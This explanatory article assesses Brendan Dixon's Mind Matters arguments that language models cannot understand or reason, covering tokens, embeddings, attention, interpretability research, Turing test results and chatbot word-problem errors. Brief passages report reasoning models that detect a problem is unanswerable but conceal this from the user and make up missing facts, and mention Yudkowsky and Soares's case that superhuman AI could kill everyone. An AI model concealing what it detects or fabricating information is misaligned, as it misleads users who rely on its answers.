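# Brendan Dixon on Large Language Models and ChatGPT

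## Who is Brendan Dixon, and what has he written about language models?

Brendan Dixon is a software architect and a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence. He writes about artificial intelligence for the center's website, Mind Matters, and since 2020 he has written there about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that these systems produce fluent text without understanding it, and that no system of this kind could understand, reason or create.

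Dixon first worked in AI at IBM in the 1980s. He built an expert system there to help diagnose software problems, according to the biography under Mind Matters' *The Chatbots’ Most Dangerous Correlations* (2025). An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. Dixon later worked as a principal engineer and development manager at start-ups and at companies including Microsoft and Amazon, mostly on other kinds of software. His biography lists no work on building language models.

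The Walter Bradley Center, which publishes Dixon, opened in Seattle on 11 July 2018 with Mind Matters as one of its two websites, according to Bill Dembski's *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. Dembski paid to start it, and Robert J. Marks, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Baylor University, became its director, Marks recalled on AI and Faith's website. The center belongs to Discovery Institute, a public policy think tank. Humanize's *Steven J. Buri on the Pro-Human Mission of Discovery Institute* lists the institute's other projects, which include a news site about intelligent design, the view that living things show the work of a designer.

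The Walter Bradley Center's mission, according to *About the Center*, is to study AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Its founding briefing paper, *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018), goes further and describes humans as "forever remaining exceptional in the face of machines". The center, which publishes Dixon, had adopted this position eighteen months before he first wrote about a language model, so agreement among its writers is weak evidence, though that doesn't refute anything he writes.

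### The articles

Mind Matters has published seven articles by Dixon that deal mainly with language models or with the case for fearing them:

- January 2020: *Did the Economist Really “Interview” an AI?*, about a magazine's published conversation with GPT-2, a model from the company OpenAI.
- May 2024: *What Chatbots Have Achieved, and What They Haven’t — and Can’t*, which compares LLMs with expert systems and denies that LLMs are creative.
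- October 2025: a four-part review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Dixon sets out their case in *Fearing the Terminator, Missing the Obvious*. He denies that LLMs capture meaning in *Fearing the Terminator* (2025) and that a machine could develop a mind in *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025). In *The Real Threat AI Poses to Us Is Created by Widespread Abuse* he argues that the danger lies in misuse, such as wrongful arrests based on faulty facial recognition.
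- December 2025: *The Chatbots’ Most Dangerous Correlations*, about chatbot errors and the ways in which people can manipulate a chatbot through the text they feed it.

On 15 June 2026, Dixon's author page listed nothing from 2026 and had a gap from 2020 to May 2024, the years in which GPT-3 and ChatGPT appeared. His colleagues wrote the site's criticism of GPT-3 in 2020, including Jonathan Bartlett's *Built to Save Us from Evil AI, OpenAI Now Dupes Us*.

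In "AI Winter Is Coming", one of his earliest articles for the site, Dixon warned that research funding would collapse again because he thought the field was nearing the limits of what massive data and many computers could do. The forecast was wrong, as LLMs came out of exactly that combination.

### How a language model works

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. To make an LLM, engineers start with random parameters and a great deal of text. The network receives a stretch of the text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The training program then compares this prediction with the actual continuation and adjusts the parameters to make that continuation a little more probable. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes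 of text from 8 million websites, according to cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's 2020 essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. Dixon suggests that recent models may have over a trillion parameters.

Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In his October 2025 account for Mind Matters, Dixon gives the example of "therapist" split into "thera" and "pist". Tokens are a compromise between whole words and single letters. A program that treated "word" and "words" as unrelated items would need more data to learn the connection, while single letters each carry too little information. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a word vector or embedding, which works like coordinates on a map with many dimensions. Training moves related tokens closer together, so "dog" ends up near "cat". Dixon's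 main argument against machine understanding starts from his view that tokens are mostly meaningless.

A prompt is the text a user gives the model to continue. In a chatbot, the whole conversation so far acts as the prompt. A prompt affects what the model produces but does not change its parameters, unlike fine-tuning, in which engineers train the model further on a smaller set of data.

The software usually picks each next token partly at random, favoring more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Marcus gave GPT-2 a short passage about a man from Delphi, Greece, and a woman from Venice, and had it complete a sentence about the language the man most likely speaks. Its answers in three runs were Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic.

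### What the expert systems could not do

Dixon's view of LLMs owes a good deal to his time at IBM. Engineers built expert systems by interviewing people who were good at a job, writing down their methods as rules and having the computer apply the rules to new cases. Dixon wrote in Mind Matters in May 2024 that his own team failed "miserably."

The trouble lay in the interviews. People "often do not clearly know what we know until we need to use it", as Dixon puts it. An engineer may look at a failing program and go straight to the likely cause without being able to state the rule that led there, and a rule that nobody can state is a rule that nobody can enter into the machine. Whatever the specialists did manage to explain was also hard to encode efficiently. In his Mind Matters review Dixon blames these failures for the "AI winter" that lasted until the early 2000s. He credits the recovery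 to the internet, which supplied text and images on nearly every topic and taught engineers to set thousands of machines to work on a single problem. These changes revived neural networks. (He dates their invention to the 1970s. "AI Winter Is Coming" had put it in the late 1950s, which is closer.)

LLMs avoid the interview because, in Dixon's words, they "don't ask, they scan." Training extracts regularities from what people have already written, including ones the writers could not have put into words. Dixon therefore concedes that LLMs have "largely solved" knowledge acquisition, and that in many cases they have solved the whole problem of capturing, encoding and applying knowledge. He had spent part of his career failing to solve that problem, and he calls his own work "embarrassingly primitive" compared with LLMs.

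This concession is bigger than the article's tone suggests, because a system that applies knowledge to a new case does at least part of what people ordinarily mean by reasoning. Dixon does not accept that inference. He describes an LLM as a "pattern catcher", which stores patterns, patterns of patterns and so on, from sentence order up to an author's voice. In the same article he calls LLMs "regurgitation machines".

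### The Economist's interview with GPT-2

Dixon's first article on a language model was about the journalist Tom Standage's interview with GPT-2 about the coming year, published in *The World in 2020*, an annual edition of The Economist. When Standage asked which technologies to watch, the model's reply was that it was hard to narrow the list, but that artificial intelligence was the most important. The introduction described the replies as "some of its (unedited) answers".

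The interview ended with a link to a Medium post in which Standage explained his method. Dixon quotes the post in Mind Matters and dates it to 9 December 2019. Standage had found that bare questions did "not produce very relevant answers". For each question, he generated five responses and selected "the most coherent, interesting or amusing". He considered the result unedited because he had not changed the wording of the answers he chose. He also wrote that GPT-2 "doesn't actually understand anything" and was no better at prediction than a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy.

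Dixon gives Standage credit for the disclosure but still calls the interview a dishonest representation of AI. He is right about the word "unedited". Although each answer was unedited, the interview as a whole was edited, because choosing what to print is a large part of editing. The disclosure may also have come late. Frank Diana (2019), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Predict the Future?*, was already directing his blog's readers to the interview on 26 November, listing its questions and inviting readers to see how GPT-2 had answered them. If both dates are correct, the interview was described as "unedited" for thirteen days before readers were told about the method.

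Selecting the best answers can make the same model look much better. Suppose, for illustration, that one GPT-2 answer in five reads well and that the answers vary independently. A reporter who prints the first answer to each question has a 20% chance of getting a good one. A reporter who generates five answers and prints the best has a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. In a five-question interview, every answer would read well about once in 3,000 interviews without selection, and about once in seven with it. Likewise, an editor who kept only the first of the three Delphi answers would have given readers the impression that the machine reliably connects a birthplace with a language.

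Marcus drew a stronger conclusion from the same case. He pointed out in The Gradient that for every answer The Economist printed, four less coherent or less funny ones went unpublished, and so "the coherence came from the reporter". That overstates the reporter's contribution. A choice among five options carries about 2.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 5), roughly what two yes-or-no questions would settle. Standage added no more than that to each answer once he had his five candidates, and GPT-2 supplied the sentences. If only one in a hundred of its answers had read well, the best of five would have done so about 5% of the time, and a whole interview of readable answers would have been almost impossible. The printed interview is therefore some evidence that GPT-2 could produce coherent replies fairly often. But readers can't tell from it how often, though the word "unedited"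 would have led them to think they could.

There was better evidence on GPT-2 than the interview. It scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus presented in December 2019, which, unlike the interview, measured how often it was right over a fixed set of questions. When Marcus prompted it with two trophies on a table and then one more, it gave a total of five.

Reports of failures should also say how many attempts were made. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post on how prompts affect the quality of a model's fiction, warns that a failed attempt "only proves that your prompt didn't work". Its author ran each of four slightly different prompts five times and reported that small changes in wording radically changed the quality. A critic who tries several questions and publishes the one the model failed has made Standage's selection in reverse. Disclosing the selection takes little effort in either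 case. The same blogger, introducing an invented GPT-3 interview with Marcus Aurelius in *The Generative Age*, told readers that he had "picked the best responses".

The Economist case is much stronger evidence about a piece of journalism than about a model. Dixon's advice to look for the background material behind any AI claim that sounds far-fetched is sound. But he also predicts that readers who follow it will nearly always come away "much less impressed with the AI", and one misleading interview cannot support such a general claim about what AI systems can do.

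### Evidence of understanding, and the possibility of it

Dixon makes two claims about language models that are easy to confuse. The evidential claim is that fluent text alone does not show that its producer understands it. The impossibility claim is that language models cannot understand, reason or create, however capable they become.

His best support for the evidential claim is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum released at MIT in 1966. ELIZA matched patterns in what a user typed and turned them into questions, like a psychotherapist who avoids contradicting a client. Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, and he later wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Dixon's explanation, in the third part of his Mind Matters review, is that people often infer minds from conversation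 alone, for example over the telephone, and that this habit misleads them when a machine imitates conversation. If a program as simple as ELIZA can give people the impression of a mind, that impression is a poor test of whether a machine has one.

It does not follow that the machine has no mind, because a positive result on a bad test isn't evidence either way. Yet the same article moves from ELIZA to the flat statement that "it's just a machine". Dixon's December 2025 article in Mind Matters makes a similar jump, but starts from a chatbot's failure. He writes that "anyone can see this for themselves", offers a chatbot's muddled answer to a sum about fruit, and ends with "mindless, unthinking machines". An error can show that a model got something wrong on one occasion, but it can't show what every possible model must lack.

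In the second part of the review, Dixon bases his claim of impossibility on how the models work. He argues that models learn from tokens and tokens lack meaning, so it is "impossible, by definition" for a model to gather meaning. This argument does not depend on ELIZA, The Economist or any chatbot's mistakes, and it would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake.

One LLM that really did reason would refute the impossibility claim but not the evidential claim, because someone would have had to establish the reasoning by a better test than how well the model writes.

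## Why does Dixon say that language models cannot understand?

Dixon gives his main reason in the second part of his October 2025 review for Mind Matters. The argument has five steps:

1. Engineers train language models on tokens rather than words.
2. Words carry meaning, but tokens are mostly meaningless.
3. Training finds only correlations between tokens.
4. A trained model therefore holds correlations and no meaning.
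5. Without meaning there is no reasoning and no mind.

The argument doesn't work, mainly because of what it assumes about tokens. There is a better argument for much the same conclusion, and it doesn't involve tokens.

### Tokens, letters and words

The fragments "thera" and "pist" may be meaningless, but so are the letters of "therapist" and the sounds people make when they say it. Speakers make every English word out of a few dozen such sounds, and people learn from books made of letters, so meaningless parts can form a meaningful whole.

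Many tokens are also whole words. The most common way of choosing tokens keeps frequent words intact and splits rare ones, as Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Tokens to Words*. By Dixon's reasoning, a model might capture the meaning of "dog" but not of "therapist", which is surely not what he believes. He writes in Mind Matters only that tokens are "often meaningless", which is too weak a claim to make meaning impossible "by definition".

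Kaplan and colleagues also tested what happens to the fragments inside a model. They took words that Llama 2, a model from Meta, normally processes as one token and split them artificially, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". Then they examined the numbers that the model computed for the last fragment at each layer, or stage of processing. In the middle layers, those numbers matched the whole original word more than 80% of the time. When the researchers added typos instead, the figure was about 40%. For words that really do take up several tokens, they fed the last fragment's numbers back into the model and prompted it to repeat the word. It produced the full word in 64% of cases at the best layers, and about 23% of the words never came back from any layer. So the model usually puts the pieces of a word together, though not always. (Identifying the word "therapist" is still a long way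 from knowing what a therapist does.)

Dixon also claims that a network trained on single characters would need more data than humanity has ever produced before it yielded meaning. Engineers had nearly tested this ten months earlier. *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) describes models trained on raw bytes, the units in which a computer stores text; one byte holds one English letter. The largest had 8 billion parameters, and the training data totaled 4 trillion bytes, far less than humanity has produced. With the same amount of training computation, the design matched Llama 3, which uses tokens. It groups bytes into patches but has no fixed vocabulary of tokens. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports an experiment without patches, in which a 27-billion-parameter model kept most of its ability after conversion to single bytes. That model had already learned from tokens, so it is weaker evidence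 about how much data a model trained on bytes from the start would need. Still, tokens can't be the reason if models like these lack meaning.

### From king to queen

Dixon's best illustration of what training does find is in his May 2024 article for Mind Matters. Take the word vector for King, subtract Male, add Female, and you get Queen. Suppose that each vector has only two numbers, one for royalty and one for gender:

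- male = (0, 1)
- female = (0, −1)
- king = (5, 1)
- queen = (5, −1)

Then king − male + female = (5, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (5, −1), which is queen. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, and the sum is usually close to the vector for "queen" rather than equal to it.

By October 2025 Dixon was describing the contents of a model as mere "this is near that" correlations. But the arithmetic in his own example works because "king" differs from "queen" in the same way that "male" differs from "female", and knowing only that "king" is close to "queen" would not tell you how they differ.

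His account also leaves out attention, the part of the network that adjusts a token's vector to its context. The map on which Dixon places dogs next to cats shows only the starting vectors, and "bank" starts with the same vector in "the river bank" and "a loan from the bank". For each token, the network scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, turns the scores into weights, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the token's own vector. Let the first number now stand for money and the second for landscape, with bank at (2, 2), river at (0, 6) and loan at (6, 0). If "river" gets a weight of one half, bank becomes (2, 2) + ½(0, 6) = (2, 5), mostly landscape. If "loan" does instead, bank becomes (5, 2), mostly money. A real model also transforms the vectors with parameters learned in training, and it repeats the process through dozens of layers.

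Kaplan and colleagues found that attention from the last fragment of a word to the fragments before it was stronger than usual in the first two layers and weaker than usual in later layers.

Dixon's two articles also conflict. In May 2024 he wrote in Mind Matters that training "captures the semantics of words", and semantics is meaning. Seventeen months later he wrote that text generators never capture "meaning as we understand it". The words "as we understand it" could reconcile the two statements, if he thinks that models capture a thin, mathematical sort of meaning but miss the human sort. That position would be reasonable, and it would fit his remark that the relationships in a model approximate meaning well enough to be useful. But it wouldn't establish his conclusion, because a system could lack human meaning and still reason with the sort it has. He also drops the qualification a few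 paragraphs later, when he says that a model cannot gather meaning at all.

### The octopus

The better argument comes from two linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They argue that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning, whether it works with characters, words or sentences. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is normally about something outside language. Text contains the expressions but not the things speakers connect them to.

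Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer similar messages that way, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is and can't help. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, the model from The Economist's interview, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

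Bender and Koller's argument is stronger than Dixon's because it identifies something that text really does lack. It is also narrower because, unlike Dixon, they accept that a system might learn some meaning if its training text came with photographs, or if its computer code came with tests of what each program should output. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, so the argument would need more work to apply to those models.

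The weak point of the octopus argument is its claim that more text would never help. Bender and Koller reason that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. But this assumes that the octopus can only memorize. Someone who has read a lot about bears can give useful advice about them without having met one. Bender and Koller could fairly answer that such a person has at least handled everyday objects like sticks, while the octopus has no experience of the things the words refer to.

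Other researchers reject their definition of meaning. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, takes the meaning of a word to be a description of the contexts in which it appears, according to *You Are Not a Parrot*, Weil's (2023) profile of Bender. (Asked how he defined meaning itself, Manning said "Honestly, I think that's difficult.") In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, or how the concept relates to other concepts. Their example is a postage stamp, which could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only online. People would still recognize it as a stamp because somebody pays for it so that a letter gets delivered. They can't have learned the concept by looking at all the things it covers. They know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery,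 and text contains a great deal of information about those relationships.

Piantadosi and Hill also cite a study in which a model trained only on text learned much about which colors resemble one another. They concede that models capture human concepts imperfectly and that perception and action would probably enrich them. Their point about method counts most against Dixon. If meaning depends on how a system's internal states relate to one another, nobody can rule it out from the training data alone, without examining those states.

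Philosophers have not settled the matter. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that theories of conceptual role traditionally require sensitivity to inference too, so a map of similar words would not be enough. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply entirely and holds that even the word "and" has no meaning when a model produces it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another response to the octopus argument. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name, and models trained on that community's writing might inherit the reference. The same work cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. That split is hard to reconcile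 with the claim that such understanding is impossible "by definition", though it doesn't show who is right.

### Steps inside a model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) have since examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have memorized the whole sentence, or it could have gone from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

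To find out, the researchers built a second network that approximates the first but is easier to interpret. It consists partly of "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept. The features suggested that Dallas led to Texas, and that Texas and "capital" together led to Austin. The researchers then tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced Texas with California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

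In another test, the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, and changing them changed how that line ended. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

Dixon wrote in Mind Matters seven months later that "we cannot identify" which parameters and paths lead to a particular output. That is too strong, though he is right that much remains unknown. The method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried. Even in those cases, it captured only a small part of what the model did, and Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the successes.

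Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, whether or not the model is writing that word. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared partway through its processing. Swapping that pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers removed the active patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

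That last experiment is good evidence for Dixon's claim that fluency alone is a poor sign of reasoning, because the model still wrote fluently without its machinery for multi-step reasoning. But it also damages his claim that there can't be any such machinery, because the intact model had it. He could reply that a pattern catcher has merely caught the pattern of cities, states and capitals, and perhaps it has. But a schoolchild who works out the capital by first remembering which state Dallas is in is also applying a general pattern to a particular case, and most people would call that reasoning, though very simple.

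Both studies come from the company that sells the model, which is a reason for some caution, but there is also outside support. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that several studies have found models computing intermediate results layer by layer. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), write that the workspace research changed partly in response to their questions. The process is also fragile. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that have both facts but fail to combine them when prompts are unlike their training material. It traces the failure to a mismatch between the layers where a fact is represented and the layers where the model needs it.

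The experiments show that a network trained to predict tokens can use an unstated intermediate step to reach an answer, which Dixon's argument doesn't allow for. They don't settle Bender and Koller's question. The Texas pattern leads to the right answers, but the experiments don't establish that it refers to a place with people in it. They also don't show whether Claude feels anything, as Anthropic acknowledges.

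### Goals and self-awareness

Dixon ends his article on tokens by asking whether a model that used whole words could develop a mind, but he doesn't answer directly. In his next article for Mind Matters, he grants for the sake of argument that models capture meaning, but says that this makes no difference. He argues that goals and desires require a sense of self and that there must be something it is like to have them, an idea he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He also denies that emergence or panpsychism, which he calls the two dominant materialist models of mind, could give a machine a mind.

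Emergence and epiphenomenalism are different ideas, though Dixon says that emergence is "generally known as epiphenomenalism". A mind emerges if it arises from the organization of simpler parts, as a traffic jam arises from cars. A traffic jam still has effects, such as making people late. Epiphenomenalism is the view that mental events result from brain events but have no effects of their own. Many people accept emergence but reject epiphenomenalism. Dixon also attributes to epiphenomenalism the claim that we only think we are conscious, but epiphenomenalists usually take consciousness to be real.

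The confusion matters because his main objection applies only to epiphenomenalism. If epiphenomenalism were true, he says, goals and plans would not exist, and we would only be attaching labels to events that were going to happen anyway. But then people would have no goals either, and the argument would no longer distinguish them from machines.

Dixon also argues that people are conscious before they learn anything, so consciousness must come from the arrangement of the brain's organic material and not from the patterns it has learned. A machine has no neurons or chemical messengers, so he calls it a "long leap of faith" to expect a mind there. He does not consider functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causes, its interactions with other states, and the behavior it leads to. A newborn's brain already has a great deal of organization before it learns much,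 so a functionalist can agree with Dixon about babies and still hold that the right organization would produce a mind in silicon.

Dixon can't show that materialism rules out machine minds without discussing functionalism, the theory most favorable to them. Functionalism may be false. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rules in a library of books. Bender and Koller retell the story to show that a system could seem to understand when nothing inside it does.

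Dixon's argument about panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic property of the material world, is stronger. (Philosophers more often treat panpsychism as an alternative to materialism than as a kind of it.) He points out that even if matter is slightly conscious, nothing suggests that the electrons in a computer are arranged in the right way to form a mind. He also mentions a version in which brains receive consciousness as a radio receives a signal, but there is no evidence that computers could do the same. This is a good reason not to infer from panpsychism that machines have minds, though it doesn't show that machine minds are impossible.

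Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require a conscious machine. When they write that an AI "wants" something, they mean that it steers toward an outcome and finds ways around obstacles, whether or not it feels anything. A chess program, for example, protects its king and sets traps, and a player who ignored this because the program had no feelings would lose. Dixon can reserve the word "goal" for conscious beings, but he would then need another word for what the chess program does, and that kind of behavior is what worries Yudkowsky and Soares. They may still be wrong about what future systems will pursue, or how dangerous it would be.

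### ELIZA and the Turing test

Dixon gave ELIZA as an example of a program in which people saw a mind. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2025) have since tested it alongside modern models in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They used the three-person version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the human.

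The interrogators were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online, who also took turns as the human witnesses. They had five minutes per game, with the two conversations side by side on a screen. The researchers gave some of the models a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked the machine as the human this often:

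| System | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4.5 with the persona seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Jones and Bergen (2026) added fifteen-minute games in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. GPT-5 with the same persona got 59%, LLaMa got 56% and ELIZA fell to 17%.

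ELIZA's score shows that most people could tell it from a person when able to compare the two. This is consistent with Dixon's story about Weizenbaum's secretary, because people can confide in a program without mistaking it for a human.

The other results support Dixon's evidential claim better than ELIZA's does. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, but it did no better on the test. The same GPT-4.5 model scored twice as high when the researchers told it how to behave. The test therefore doesn't measure understanding. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

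## What do his examples of chatbot errors show?

In his December 2025 article in Mind Matters, Dixon describes a test he ran on ChatGPT. He told it that Sally has 122,291,744 apples, Eddy has 9,264,852 oranges and Bobby has 3,745 more apples than Eddy, then asked how many apples Bobby has. ChatGPT added 3,745 to Eddy's 9,264,852 oranges and answered 9,268,597.

The addition is correct. But Dixon never said how many apples Eddy has, so nobody could work out how many Bobby has. ChatGPT avoided the problem by changing the question. Its first line gives Bobby 3,745 more apples "than Eddy has oranges", without mentioning that Dixon wrote something else. It could reasonably have said that "oranges" looked like a slip and done the sum on that assumption.

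Dixon reports one answer from "the latest ChatGPT" and doesn't name the model, so his test can't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake. Researchers have measured how often models and children make this mistake on similar questions.

### The age of the captain

In 1980, researchers in France told young schoolchildren that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain is. Of the first and second graders, 78% calculated an age, according to Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*. The usual answer was 36.

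Jiménez and Verschaffel (2014), in *Development of Children's Solutions of Non-Standard Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, gave 300 Spanish pupils a word problem with the same gap as Dixon's. Maria has 13 euros and her friend Ana gives her 7. How much money does Ana have now? Only 18.3% of the pupils explained that they couldn't tell, ranging from 2% in first grade to 34% in sixth. Most of the others did some calculation with 13 and 7. About 16% of the wrong answers came from children who noticed the gap and filled it themselves, much as ChatGPT did with Eddy's oranges. For example, some decided that Ana had started with 7 euros and so had none left.

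Most seven-year-olds make this mistake too, so it doesn't prove that whoever makes it is mindless. Jiménez and Verschaffel think that children learn from school that every sum has an answer. In three Spanish textbook series, at most 3.1% of addition problems had missing or superfluous information. ChatGPT may make the mistake for a different reason. Strohmaier and colleagues argue that models go straight from the words to a calculation without forming any picture of the situation. We can't tell which explanation is right from a wrong answer alone.

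### Questions that models should decline

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning were on average 24% worse at declining to answer than the models they came from, and often made up the missing information. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

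*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, which can internally detect that a problem is unsolvable without telling the user. So a model's failure to object doesn't prove that it couldn't detect a flaw in the question.

Strohmaier and colleagues gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each. Acceptable answers rose from 51% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80% for GPT-5 on a set of problems from research with schoolchildren. Most of those problems were designed to catch people who calculate without thinking. The models' refusals to answer were mostly on questions like the captain's. The models did worse when the flaw was less obvious. One GPT-4.1 response included the comment "unusual, but let's continue" about minus three peaches.

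Some models from early 2026 do far better than others. Arena, which ranks AI models, describes a set of 100 questions that use real technical terms in ways that make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly objected to 91% of them. OpenAI's best result was 48%, for GPT-5.4, up from 12% for GPT-4o. The graders were three AI models, one of them Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. But all of these systems are LLMs, so a fault that one company's models mostly avoid can't result simply from being an LLM.

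Dixon blames errors like the one about apples on out-of-distribution prompts, meaning prompts unlike the model's training material. There is good evidence that such prompts cause errors. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a study in which the score of one version of GPT-3 fell from 19.7% to 5.0% when researchers put larger numbers into the same problems. In another study, GPT-4o's score fell from 97% to 50% when researchers chained ten problems together.

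Yet they also rewrote 20 problems from PISA, an international school test, with new settings, in case the models had seen the originals in training. OpenAI's o3 solved every original and every rewritten problem on all five attempts, so an unfamiliar setting alone evidently didn't make it fail.

In any case, Dixon's sum looks like thousands of textbook sums, and ChatGPT treated it as one. A better version of his explanation is that the model followed a familiar pattern where it didn't apply. Strohmaier and colleagues found that refusing to answer is rarely the right response to the problems used in LLM research, which would help explain this. But Dixon needs a way to say beforehand which prompts are out of distribution, because if he applies the term only after a model fails, no result could count against his explanation.

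### GPT-3's mistakes in 2020

In a July 2020 Mind Matters article, Dixon's colleague Jonathan Bartlett reported that GPT-3 did arithmetic correctly with numbers of up to three digits but made errors with longer ones, and that its output described a blade of grass as having one eye. In *#6 A Conversation Bot Is Cool*, a Mind Matters podcast transcript, he added that it would name a US president for the year 1600.

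The tests came from the software engineer Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. Lacker's arithmetic questions were mostly about counting. GPT-3 correctly put 999 before 1,000 but put "nine thousand and ninety-nine" before 10,000. Asked who was president of the United States in 1600, it answered Queen Elizabeth I, which Lacker called a good guess "in a sense" because she ruled territory connected with the later country.

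Lacker says he was looking for questions that would stump GPT-3. He began each session with the same five sample questions, all sensible and all answered, so they didn't show GPT-3 how to respond to nonsense. He linked to another user's prompt that got it to handle nonsense questions better. Bartlett's article leaves this out, though his examples are accurate for the prompt Lacker used.

Later models no longer make most of the errors Dixon lists. The ChatGPT in Dixon's test correctly added a four-digit number to a seven-digit one, and o3 solved all 213 ordinary word problems in the study by Strohmaier and colleagues in each of five attempts. Nonsense questions remain harder, as GPT-5.4's 48% result shows.

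Success on a published list of questions may not mean much, though. *Is Open AI Cooking the Books on GPT-3?* (2022), a blog post, pointed out that about 40 contractors were labeling training data for OpenAI, and suggested that they were correcting GPT-3's known mistakes by hand. Even if they weren't, the possibility is a good reason to prefer new questions, so the rewritten PISA problems are better evidence of progress than another question about grass.

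### Yellow and the school bus

Dixon's best evidence of a general fault is a 2024 paper by Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* They asked GPT-4o to complete a sentence about the job of a man who likes yellow, and it made him a school bus driver. They call it semantic leakage when an irrelevant word in the prompt influences the answer through its associations.

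They wrote 109 prompts containing such a word and paired each with a control prompt that left it out. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the answer to the prompt with the word was closer in meaning to that word, with ties counting as half. A model with no leakage should score about 50%. Thirteen models scored between 61% and 86% across the different ways of measuring similarity.

GPT-4o scored 77% on one measure, which could happen even if only 54% of its answers leaked. If the other 46% split evenly, the score would be 54 + 23 = 77%. Two people who didn't know the study's purpose also compared answers from Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, and their judgments gave a score of 67%.

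The school bus driver is one of the milder examples. There is no right answer about the man's job, and a person completing the sentence might also assume that the mention of yellow was relevant. Two other errors are harder to excuse. GPT-4o wrote that a woman who "got cold feet" about speaking had an injured ankle the next day, and a smaller Llama model wrote that the father of a boy who likes tigers works as a tiger in a zoo.

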